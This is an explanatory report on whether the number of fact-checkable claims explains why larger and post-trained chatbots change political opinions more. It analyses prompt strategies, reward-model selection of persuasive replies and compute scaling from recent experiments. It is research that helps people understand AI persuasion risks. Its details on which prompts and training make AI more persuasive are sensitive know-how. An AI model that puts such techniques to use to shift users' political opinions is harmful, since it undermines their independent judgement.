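# Does claim density explain why larger and post-trained AI models persuade better?

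## What is claim density, and what would it mean for it to explain AI persuasion?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's political opinions in a few minutes of written conversation, and some do this much better than others. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models and found that those built with more computing power tended to persuade better, as did models given certain kinds of further training. In the same experiments, whatever made a model more persuasive usually also made it state more facts, or at least more factual-sounding claims that someone could check.

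Claim density, which the papers usually call information density, is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. A larger model may persuade better because it gives people more facts. But it may also choose better arguments, answer objections more aptly and write more clearly, and the extra claims it makes may add little to its persuasiveness. The question is how much of the extra persuasion comes from the extra claims themselves.

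### What counts as a claim

Suppose a chatbot has instructions to persuade a woman that her town should make its buses free, and she objects that this would cost too much. The chatbot replies: "That is a fair worry, and nobody wants a higher council tax. But Norbridge scrapped its bus fares in 2019, and passenger numbers rose by 40% within two years. The scheme costs the town £2 million a year. Buses take people to work, and a decent town should help everyone get there." She asks where Norbridge gets the money. "Norbridge pays for it out of parking charges, which raised £3 million last year," the chatbot answers. "Would you use the bus more often if it were free?"

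This invented conversation contains five claims. Three are in the first reply: the end of fares in 2019, the 40% rise in passengers and the £2 million cost. The second reply adds two, that parking charges pay for the scheme and that they raised £3 million. The sympathy at the start and the question at the end contain nothing that can be checked, and the line about a decent town is a value judgement. "Buses take people to work" is a statement of fact, but the 2025 study's counting rules exclude obvious facts. Someone might count the end of fares and the rise in passengers as one claim, for a total of four. The count doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so it would still be five if Norbridge had never scrapped fares.

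### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a policy statement, for instance that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They then answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. Next, they talked with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. Participants needed only two turns to earn the fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The three studies used 707 policy statements, some left-leaning and some right-leaning.

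A control group went through the same steps without any attempt at persuasion. Most of them chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, office work or iPhones. The persuasive effect is the average opinion after the conversation among people the AI tried to persuade, minus the control group's average, in percentage points (pp) of the 0–100 scale. If the first group averages 62 and the control group 53, the effect is 9pp. This comparison removes any change in opinion that comes merely from answering the same questions twice.

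Participants were randomly assigned to a model and to one of eight prompts for it. One prompt instructed the model to persuade with facts and evidence, another to tell stories, and another simply to be as persuasive as it could. Random assignment should make the groups who talked to different models alike in everything else, so a difference in their opinions afterwards is an effect of the models.

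Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 distinct participants in the methods section of their accepted manuscript. The published abstract and the earlier preprint, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), give the number of participants as 76,977, but that figure counts responses. It is the sum of the three samples (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), and many people took part in more than one. The overlap should matter little for comparisons within a single sample.

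### How the researchers counted

There were too many conversations for people to read, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the fact-checkable claims in each message that a model had written. They told it to keep any place, date or source that a claim depended on, to word each claim so that it could be checked without the rest of the message, and to skip anything very obvious or extremely common knowledge. GPT-4o processed each message separately, so a figure that a chatbot repeated later in the conversation would presumably count twice.

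The procedure yielded 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. That is about 0.7 claims a message, a ratio which the authors do not report but which follows from their totals. Since there were some 202,000 more messages than claims, at least 30% of messages must have contained no claim at all. The supplement lists roughly 91,800 persuasive conversations, which gives about five claims in each. (In one analysis, which appears to leave out the first round of conversations in Study 1, Hackenburg and colleagues give an average of 5.6.)

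To test GPT-4o's counts, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages by hand. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Individually, one fact-checker's counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.93 and the other's at 0.69, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o therefore differed from the fact-checkers about as much as they differed from each other, which is reassuring for a task that requires judgment.

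The test has limits. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to spread evenly from zero to ten claims, which tends to raise a correlation. A correlation also doesn't reveal consistent errors, so a counter that missed every third claim could still score close to 1. The more worrying problem here would be a counter whose errors differ between models, perhaps because it finds more claims in polished prose. To address this, the researchers repeated their analyses using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and the results were much the same. However, people may well report having learned something because their minds have just changed.

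### Per conversation, per message, per 100 words

In these papers, claim density is a total, although the word "density" suggests a rate. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers helped to lead the study, likewise describes information density as the "sheer volume" of fact-checkable claims. The bus conversation has a claim density of five, with 2.5 claims per message and, at 80 words, a little over six claims per 100 words. One of these numbers can rise without the others rising.

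Claims per conversation and claims per message diverge as measures when conversations differ in length. In the second round of Study 1, when GPT-4o knew nothing about the participant beforehand, it averaged 7.9 messages per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 9.2 with the prompt to draw out the participant's own views first. It therefore had more messages in which to make claims with the second prompt, an advantage that affects a comparison per conversation but not one per message.

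Reply length matters even more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. A persuader who writes more than five times as much can make several times as many claims in a conversation while making fewer per 100 words. When 43 of the debaters came back after coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims per conversation. If the number of messages stayed about the same, they also made roughly 29% more claims per 100 words. A count of claims per conversation can't separate these two changes, and readers will probably take "dense" to mean only more claims per 100 words.

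### Scale and post-training

Model scale means the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and usually compare models by factors of ten. The models in the 2025 study range from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small open model, to an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. Developers of closed models seldom publish the figure, and outside estimates are imprecise. The study's accepted manuscript contains two values for GPT-4o, one four times the other.

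Post-training is any training or selection that comes after pre-training. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Companies such as OpenAI each have their own methods and keep the details private, so two releases of GPT-4o can behave quite differently even though outsiders believe they are equal in scale. To measure the effect of scale more cleanly, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations.

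They also tried post-training models to be more persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model continues its training on example conversations and learns to imitate them. They used 9,270 conversations from Study 1 that left people closer to the model's position than their starting views and backgrounds would predict.

A reward model (RM) leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. It is a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and the researchers built theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 candidate replies (20 in Study 3), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Neither method rewards a model for stating facts as such, so if either one raises the number of claims, the rise is a by-product of imitating or selecting replies that seemed persuasive.

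### What it would mean for claims to explain the gain

A mediator is a variable that a cause changes and through which it produces part of its effect. In a standard example, two genetic variants raise the risk of lung cancer, and researchers have tried to work out how much of the increase, if any, comes from carriers smoking more. In this report, the cause is a difference in scale or post-training between two models, the proposed mediator is the number of claims, and the outcome is opinion after the conversation.

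Cheng, Spiegelman and Li (2021), in *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion via the product method*, set out the usual calculation. It takes two equations. The first predicts the number of claims from the model that the participant met, and gives the extra claims that the better model makes, γ₁. The second predicts opinion from the model and the number of claims together. It gives the effect of one more claim with the model held fixed, β₂, and the part of the better model's advantage that remains when the number of claims is held fixed, β₁. Then:

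indirect effect = (change in claims caused by the model difference) × (effect of one more claim) = γ₁ × β₂

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect = γ₁β₂ + β₁

share mediated = indirect effect ÷ total effect = γ₁β₂ ÷ (γ₁β₂ + β₁)

Suppose a smaller model makes 4 claims per conversation and moves opinion by 6pp, while a larger one makes 10 claims and moves opinion by 9pp. The total effect of using the larger model is 3pp, and it makes 6 more claims. If each additional claim adds 0.2pp, the indirect effect through claims is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2pp, and the share mediated is 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%. The other 1.8pp must come from something else about the larger model.

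With the same 3pp gap, other values would tell other stories:

| Invented case | Extra claims | Effect of one more claim (pp) | Gain through claims (pp) | Gain by other routes (pp) | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mediation | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Partial mediation | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 40% |
| No mediation: claims do not persuade | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| No mediation: no extra claims | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |

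If both models made the same number of claims and nothing else changed, the larger model would lose its whole 3pp advantage under full mediation, keep 1.8pp under partial mediation, and keep all 3pp under no mediation. Without such a test, the cases are hard to tell apart, because the model with more claims is also more persuasive in three of the four rows, including one where the number of claims has no effect on persuasion.

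The share can also come out above 100% or below zero. Suppose that the larger model's extra claims add 2pp but its duller style takes away 1pp. The total effect is then 1pp and the indirect effect is 2pp, so the share is 200%. According to the paper on *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, the share is not interpretable when the paths have opposite signs, and it is unstable unless the sample is large. Even a study with tens of thousands of conversations can still be too small for this purpose, because a claim about scale in general rests on a comparison of models, and the scale analysis included only 17.

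The formula also rests on assumptions, some of which persuasion experiments meet better than others. Assigning models at random gives a trustworthy estimate of the change in claims. The effect of one more claim is much harder to establish, because the 2025 study did not assign the number of claims at random. Participants could leave after two turns, so those who found the subject interesting stayed and received more claims, and they may already have been easier or harder to persuade.

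The models raise a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues require that nothing affecting both the mediator and the outcome be a result of the cause. A larger model that knows more about a subject could break this rule, since its knowledge would produce both more claims and better arguments. The analysis would then attribute the arguments' effect to the claims, and the estimated share mediated would be too high. Random errors in counting claims have the opposite effect, because they weaken the measured link between claims and opinion.

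Using the simple formula also means assuming that each additional claim adds the same amount of persuasion, whichever model makes it and however many claims came before. By comparing prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim is associated with about 0.30pp more persuasion. But a prompt that asks for facts changes the kind of argument a model makes as well as the number of claims in it, so 0.30pp is the effect of one more claim only if the prompt's other changes didn't affect persuasion.

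## How closely does persuasion track the number of claims?

In the 2025 experiments, the prompts that led models to make more claims also tended to persuade people more. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the eight prompts at random, so the prompts caused both differences.

The basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each specified a strategy. For information, the model was to lead with evidence, favour facts the person was unlikely to know, and cite studies and experts. For debate, it was to combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections. For norms, it was to give signs that other people, especially people like the person it was talking to, agreed with the policy. For storytelling, it was to use personal stories. For moral reframing, it was to find out what the person valued and fit the policy to it. For deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep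 campaigning, it was to ask open questions and listen before arguing. A mixed prompt described all six strategies and let the model choose among them.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 11.9 | +2.29 |
| Mixed | 6.8 | +1.37 |
| Debate | 7.3 | +1.26 |
| Norms | 6.4 | +0.04 |
| Basic | 2.9 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 3.8 | −0.02 |
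| Moral reframing | 1.7 | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | 1.8 | −1.53 |

The persuasion figures are the paper's averages over four rounds of conversations (two in Study 1 and one each in Studies 2 and 3), with more weight on the more precise rounds. The paper does not combine claim counts across rounds, so the counts here are simple averages of the published figures for the same four rounds.

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60pp relative to the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34pp. Norms and storytelling did about as well as the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both techniques have a good record when humans use them, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they may work less well when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find AI less empathic.

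The models seemed to follow their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for each strategy, and conversations scored highest, on average, for the strategy in their prompt, though no human checked the grades.

### From eight prompts to 0.30pp per claim

To turn this pattern into a number, the researchers first set aside the control group and sorted the persuasive conversations by round and prompt. Four rounds of eight prompts make 32 groups. For each group they calculated two averages, the number of claims per conversation and the participants' opinion afterwards. They then fitted a line through the 32 pairs:

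average opinion = starting level for that round + 0.30 × average number of claims

The rounds differed in their policy issues and models, so each needs its own starting level. The line therefore depends only on comparisons between prompts within a round.

A Bayesian meta-regression gave a slope of 0.30pp per claim, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38, so a prompt that added ten claims would go with about 3pp more persuasion. A meta-regression treats each group's average as the result of a small separate study and allows for the error in each average. Here the average opinions have standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.4pp. "Bayesian" means that the output is a range of plausible values with probabilities attached.

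An ordinary straight line through the 32 published averages also has a slope of 0.30. Separate fits for each round, which the paper does not report, have slopes of 0.40 and 0.42 for the two rounds of Study 1, 0.38 for Study 2 and 0.26 for Study 3. Study 3 has the most influence on the overall slope because its averages range from 2 to 22 claims and it supplies roughly 70% of the variation in claims. The 0.30pp figure therefore mostly reflects the frontier models of early 2025. The lower slope in Study 3 may mean that further claims add less when there are already many, or that those models' claims were less persuasive to begin with.

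Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the correlation between claims and opinion across prompts, which measures how closely the points lie along the line rather than how steep the line is. The preprint gives r = 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, and the accepted manuscript gives 0.77, from 0.09 to 0.99. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two quantities have in common. In the preprint that share is 58%, with an interval from 0.25% to 98%, so the number of claims could account for almost all of the variation in how prompts perform or almost none of it.

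The slope is estimated much more precisely than the correlation, probably because the 32 averages come from the same eight prompts, each used four times. If the information prompt persuades people for some reason unrelated to its claims, it will do so in every round, and the repeated results will look like independent evidence. An ordinary regression that treats the 32 averages as independent gives almost exactly the published interval for the slope, which suggests that the published interval makes little allowance for the repetition and is too narrow.

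Still, the lower end of the interval for the correlation looks too low. Simple correlations within the four rounds, calculated from the published averages, are between 0.83 and 0.95. They remain high without the information prompt, at 0.77 to 0.95. Claims and persuasion clearly rose together across these eight prompts, but eight are too few to establish how strong the correlation would be across prompts in general.

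### The 44% and 75% figures

The slope uses only differences between prompts. In a supplementary analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues examined how well the number of claims predicts persuasion across all their conditions. Each condition is a combination of study, model, post-training method, prompt and personalisation (whether the model received information about the participant). There were several hundred conditions, many with only a few dozen participants, so a condition's raw average could be far off by chance.

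The first stage deals with this noise by training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the number of claims from the features of a condition. If the new GPT-4o makes many claims in general and the information prompt raises claims in general, the forest can use both facts to predict the number of claims in a condition that combines them. The researchers used only out-of-fold predictions, which come from splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a forest trained on the others. A talkative participant who drew out 30 claims therefore couldn't influence the prediction for their own conversation.

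The second stage compares three regressions that predict a participant's final opinion:

1. a baseline, which uses the participant's opinion beforehand and the study they were in;
2. the baseline plus the predicted number of claims;
3. an upper bound, which also adds the predictions of a second random forest, trained directly on the average change of opinion in each condition.

Each regression has an R², the share of the variation in final opinions that it accounts for. The authors describe the comparison in words, and it appears to amount to this:

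share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) ÷ (R² of upper bound − R² of baseline)

Suppose the baseline has an R² of 0.6000, because most people end up near where they started. If adding claims raises it to 0.6044 and the upper bound is 0.6100, then claims account for 0.0044 of a possible 0.0100, or 44%. (These R² values are invented.)

The real analysis gave 44% for all conditions and 75% for developer post-trained models alone. Both are shares of the differences between conditions, not between people. Hackenburg and colleagues report these shares without intervals. The shares may also be somewhat high, because if the second forest missed some real differences between conditions, the upper bound would be too low and the share too large.

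It is tempting to conclude that 44% of what a larger or better-trained model gains comes from its extra claims. That doesn't follow, because the 44% pools every cause of variation in the experiments, including the prompts. An invented experiment with two models and two prompts shows the difference:

| | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 4 claims, 6pp | 14 claims, 9pp |
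| Larger model | 4 claims, 9pp | 14 claims, 12pp |

The information prompt adds ten claims and 3pp of persuasion, and we can suppose that the claims cause all of that gain. The larger model also adds 3pp, but without making more claims. Across the four conditions, the number of claims accounts for half of the variation in persuasion, even though it explains all of the prompt's gain and none of the larger model's. If the prompt had added 6pp instead, that share would have risen to 80%, but claims would still explain none of the larger model's gain.

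The prompts also account for much of the variation in claims in the real experiments. In Study 3, conversations averaged 2.1 claims with moral reframing and 21.8 with the information prompt. By comparison, using the reward model with the open models in Study 2 added 1.15 claims. A pooled figure will therefore mostly reflect differences between prompts.

The gap between 44% and 75% supports the same conclusion. The 75% figure excludes the open models with identical post-training, which provide the cleanest test of scale. Including them lowers the share of variation explained to 44%, so claims probably explain less than 44% of the variation among those models. The authors do not give a separate figure for this group.

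### Random prompts, but not random claims

Hackenburg and colleagues call information density "a key mechanism" behind the gains in persuasion. Random assignment shows that the information prompt increased both the number of claims and persuasion, but not that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. If a school assigned pupils to teachers at random, and the pupils of the teacher who set the most homework learned the most, the homework might be the reason, or that teacher might also explain things better.

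The slope can be read as the effect of one more claim only if the prompt affects opinion solely by changing the number of claims, an assumption statisticians call an exclusion restriction. The wording of the information prompt makes this assumption hard to believe. Besides a request for facts, it included instructions to use analogies, break complex material into digestible pieces, correct misconceptions, build a logical case and present everything clearly and authoritatively. Any of these could persuade people without adding claims. A prompt could also change the length or tone of replies, or how closely they address what the person just wrote.

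Study 3 allows a partial test. If only the number of claims mattered, two prompts that produced the same number of claims would be equally persuasive, whatever the shape of the relationship. Conversations averaged 12.4 claims with the mixed prompt and 12.0 with the norms prompt, but opinion afterwards was 2.8pp higher with the mixed prompt, a difference about six times its standard error. The information prompt had an equally large advantage over the basic prompt in the same study, but with more than 17 extra claims per conversation.

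The norms prompt also persuaded people slightly less than the basic prompt in Study 3, by 0.9pp, even though it produced nearly three times as many claims (12.0 against 4.3). At 0.30pp per claim, it should have persuaded them about 2.3pp more. Its instructions asked for statistics on local support, endorsements and social trends, all of which can be checked and so count as claims. But learning that 60% of one's neighbours favour free buses may be less persuasive than learning what the buses would do for the town. If so, information could still be what persuades people, but the number of claims would be a poor measure of it.

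Comparing individual conversations that used the same prompt might avoid the problem, since some contain many more claims than others, but it requires a different assumption. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, call it sequential ignorability, and it has two parts. First, the treatment (here, the prompt) must be as good as random, which the experiment ensures. Second, among people with the same treatment and the same measured background, the mediator (here, the number of claims) must also be as good as random, meaning that it is unrelated to anything else that affects their final opinion.

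Randomizing prompts does not ensure the second part, since people's interest in the subject can still affect both how many claims they receive and how easily they change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping by prompt, because about as many interested people should have been assigned to each prompt. But their slope then depends on the exclusion restriction.

Data cannot confirm the second part of sequential ignorability, so Imai, Keele and Tingley recommend a sensitivity analysis. It calculates how strong a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome would have to be to reduce the estimated indirect effect to zero. The 2025 study does not include this analysis.

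Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) are more pessimistic in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, a paper on mediation in psychology. They argue that even experiments designed to change a mediator often go wrong, because it is hard to change one mediator without changing others. They add that effects differ between people, which can make the calculation wrong even if there are no other problems. Suppose half of the participants get 10 extra claims, each worth 0.1pp to them, and the other half get 2 extra claims, each worth 0.5pp. Everyone gains 1pp through claims. But the average person gets 6 extra claims, and the average claim effect is 0.3pp, so multiplying the averages gives 1.8pp, nearly double the true effect. Something like this could easily happen in a conversation, because the people who ask for the most facts may be the hardest to persuade.

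### The same pattern across several levers

The best reply to these doubts is that persuasion and claims also tended to rise together when Hackenburg and colleagues changed the model or applied the reward model, not only when they changed the prompt. Where the reward model added fewer claims, as it did with developer post-trained models, it also added less persuasion. A rival explanation based on the wording of one prompt would have to explain all these cases too. Hackenburg and colleagues add that earlier experiments on persuasion between humans, such as tests of campaign messages, also found that richer information persuades people better.

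The reply is partly convincing, because unrelated side effects are unlikely to accompany extra claims each time. But the same side effect, such as better arguments, could accompany them in every case, even though the levers are separate. A larger model's knowledge could produce both more claims and better arguments, and training with a reward model that scores persuasive replies highly may select for both.

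If claims were doing the work by themselves, we would also expect each extra claim to bring a similar amount of persuasion whichever lever produced it. The four models in Study 3 allow a comparison, since all of them used the information prompt in some conversations and the seven other prompts in the rest. The last column follows from the published averages:

| Model | Claims: other prompts → information prompt | Persuasive effect: other prompts → information prompt (pp) | Gain per extra claim (pp) |
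|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 0.19 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 0.13 |

The information prompt raised both claims and persuasion with every model, as the authors' account predicts, but the sizes of the increases fit that account less well. Grok-3 added the most claims, about 22, and gained 2.8pp in persuasion, while GPT-4.5 added 14 claims and gained 5.0pp. Grok-3 had only about 2,000 conversations, so the difference between those two gains could be due to chance.

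The authors emphasise that the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o, and they describe both differences as statistically significant. The evidence is strong for GPT-4.5 in Study 3 (p ≤ 0.001), but for the newer GPT-4o the supplement gives p = 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The reward model's effect is harder to explain by the number of claims. With the open models in Study 2, it added 2.32pp of persuasion and 1.15 claims, or about 2pp per extra claim, nearly seven times the slope across prompts. Either the claims it added were far more persuasive than the ones prompts added, or most of its gain came from something other than the number of claims.

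## Do larger models persuade more because they make more claims?

Larger models persuade better, at least among models with the same post-training. Extra claims may be the reason, but the 2025 study does not report how the number of claims changes with model size. A 2024 experiment suggested that small models persuade less because they often fail to write a usable argument.

### Single messages in 2024

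*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on 25,982 adults in the United States in the spring of 2024. People in the AI group read one message of about 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues, without any conversation, and then gave their opinion. A control group gave theirs without reading anything. To keep post-training constant, the researchers trained each open base model on the same ordinary instructions. They also included two leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo.

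Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77pp. Multiplying the number of parameters by about 2.7 (one unit on the natural log scale) added 1.26pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87). Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9pp, whatever its starting size. Adding 7 billion parameters produces that gain in a model that has 7 billion, but only 0.03pp in one that has 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, was not significantly less persuasive than the two commercial models.

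To find out why, the researchers scored the messages for word count, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, moral language and emotional language, but none of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was what they called task completion, which measured whether a message was legible, stayed on the assigned issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher. When the researchers added task completion to their regression, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

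Task completion was thus an earlier candidate for the mediator, and on these figures it could account for most or all of the advantage of size. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and in 2024 they wrote only that the data were consistent with task completion explaining the advantage. Their caution is justified because they did not assign task completion at random, and in a sample of 24 models, any score that rises closely with size will also appear to explain the effects of everything else that rises with size.

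The 2024 experiment provides little evidence about claims because the researchers did not count them. They considered that larger models might write longer, more detailed messages and so give people more new information. Word count did not matter, but the messages were all of similar length, and a model has little room to make many more claims than another in 200 words. It has much more room in a conversation.

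If task completion were the whole explanation, size would soon stop mattering, because the commercial models of 2024 already had perfect scores.

### Conversations in 2025

For their scale analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of each of 17 models, leaving out the versions with persuasion post-training. They then fitted a line to these effects against the logarithm of pre-training compute, first for all the models and then for two groups separately:

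| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| 10 open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| 7 models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Only the second row separates the effect of scale from that of post-training. Qwen1.5-72B was tested in two versions with the same pre-training. The version with the researchers' post-training moved opinion by 6.3pp, and the version with its developer's post-training moved it by 8.7pp. This 2.4pp difference is larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so differences in post-training can hide an effect of scale or be mistaken for one. The first row has a milder form of this problem, since most of its largest models are also the ones with developer post-training.

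The interval in the third row includes both a loss of more than 1pp and a gain as large as the one in the second row, so the result does not show that scale stops mattering in commercial models. Still, the two slopes differ by 1.39pp, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72, so the weaker pattern among commercial models is probably not just noise. For instance, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both are probably much larger.

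Even among the ten open models, the gain from extra compute was uneven. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinion by 1.2pp. Qwen1.5-7B, with 23 times as much compute, moved it by 5.4pp, and Llama 3.1 405B, with 217 times as much as Qwen1.5-7B, moved it by 8.7pp. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was therefore about 3.1pp between the two Qwen models and 1.4pp between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a curve, which predicted the results for these ten models slightly better than the straight line, but not by enough for them to prefer it.

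A steep rise among the smallest models is what we would expect if persuasion depends on task completion. A model with half a billion parameters may struggle to hold a sensible conversation, which may be why 10.6% of the people who talked to it dropped out before giving their final opinion, compared with 2.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the 1.83pp may therefore come from models becoming coherent enough to argue, rather than from stating more facts.

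### Six more claims for every tenfold increase

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their discussion that, insofar as factors such as model scale, post-training and prompting increased the number of claims, they also increased persuasion. The published evidence does not show that scale increased the number of claims. The main figures give the number of claims by prompt and by post-training. The supplement gives it by model, but only for GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the two versions of GPT-4o. None of these four models is in the group that received identical post-training, and neither the paper nor the supplement includes an estimate of how the number of claims changes with compute.

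It is possible to work out how steep that slope would have to be. Comparisons between prompts suggest about 0.30pp of persuasion per claim, so for claims alone to explain the gain from scale, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add

1.83 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 6.1 claims per conversation.

The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims. The largest of the ten open models used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases, so it would have had to make nearly 23 more claims per conversation.

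The published averages show that Llama 3.1 405B could not have averaged 23 claims per conversation. The first round of Study 1, which included all ten open models, had 22,149 persuasive conversations with an average of 3.9 claims each, or about 87,000 claims in total. Llama 3.1 405B held 4,382 of these conversations. At 23 claims per conversation, it would have made about 100,000 claims, more than the total for all 13 models in the round.

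The same averages also put a ceiling on how much claims could have risen with scale. Suppose that the number of claims rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, and that the smallest model made no claims at all. Suppose too that the three models with developer post-training in that round made none, so that all 87,000 claims came from the ten open models. Then:

steepest possible rise = total claims ÷ sum over models of (conversations × tenfold steps above the smallest model)

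= 87,000 ÷ 31,000 ≈ 2.8 claims per tenfold increase

If each claim adds 0.30pp, 2.8 claims add 0.84pp, or 46% of the 1.83pp gain. The paper does not include this calculation or the six-claims figure.

The true share is probably lower, because the commercial models certainly made some of the claims. GPT-4o, which held 30% of the conversations in that round, averaged about 3 claims per conversation in the next one. If all three developer post-trained models made claims at that rate, the steepest possible rise falls to 1.9 claims, worth 0.58pp or 32% of the gain. On the other hand, the prompts in this particular round give a slope of 0.40pp per claim, not 0.30pp:

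| Claims by the three developer post-trained models | Steepest rise in claims per tenfold increase | Share of the 1.83pp at 0.30pp per claim | Share at 0.40pp per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 46% | 61% |
| About 3 per conversation | 1.9 | 32% | 42% |

These ceilings assume that the number of claims rises steadily with model size. If it jumped at one size and was flat elsewhere, a single slope would describe it badly. A larger model's individual claims may also be more persuasive, in which case claims could explain more of the gain than the ceilings in the table. But that extra share would come from better claims, and the proposal is that larger models persuade more by making more claims.

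### Counts for the commercial models

The four models with published counts allow a more direct but less clean comparison. The next table compares GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using only conversations without the information prompt. The compute ratios come from the estimates in the scale analysis, and the expected gain is the extra claims times 0.30pp.

| Model and study | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Extra claims | Expected gain (pp) | Actual gain (pp) |
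|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Study 2 | 5.5 times | 5.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.5, Study 3 | 5.5 times | 5.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Grok-3, Study 3 | 12 times | 10.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Here the number of claims does rise fast enough. In Study 3, GPT-4.5 made about 7 more claims per tenfold increase in compute and Grok-3 about 9 more, both above the 6 required by the calculation. GPT-4.5's gain in persuasion is also at least as large as expected from its additional claims.

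Grok-3 does not fit this pattern. It made four times as many claims as GPT-4o but was only 0.5pp more persuasive. That difference is not statistically significant, and its interval (−0.4 to 1.4) lies well below the expected 3.0pp. Either Grok-3's additional claims each added much less than 0.30pp, or something else about the model cancelled their effect.

We also can't attribute the extra claims to scale. The March 2025 GPT-4o is probably no larger than the August 2024 version, yet it made more claims than GPT-4.5 under the same prompts. If post-training alone can add that many claims, the higher counts of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 may come as much from post-training as from size. Claim counts for the ten open models would be much better evidence.

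### A newer model with the same prompt

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They used the 2025 study's information prompt word for word and counted claims with the same GPT-4o procedure. The model made 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, against 0.70 in the 2025 study. This difference may not mean that models make more claims as they advance.

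Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call the newer model the most obvious explanation for this near-tripling, but say they cannot be certain because they did not run a controlled comparison. They selected 60 issues on which the 2025 models had been especially persuasive, and their conversations lasted at most six rounds instead of ten.

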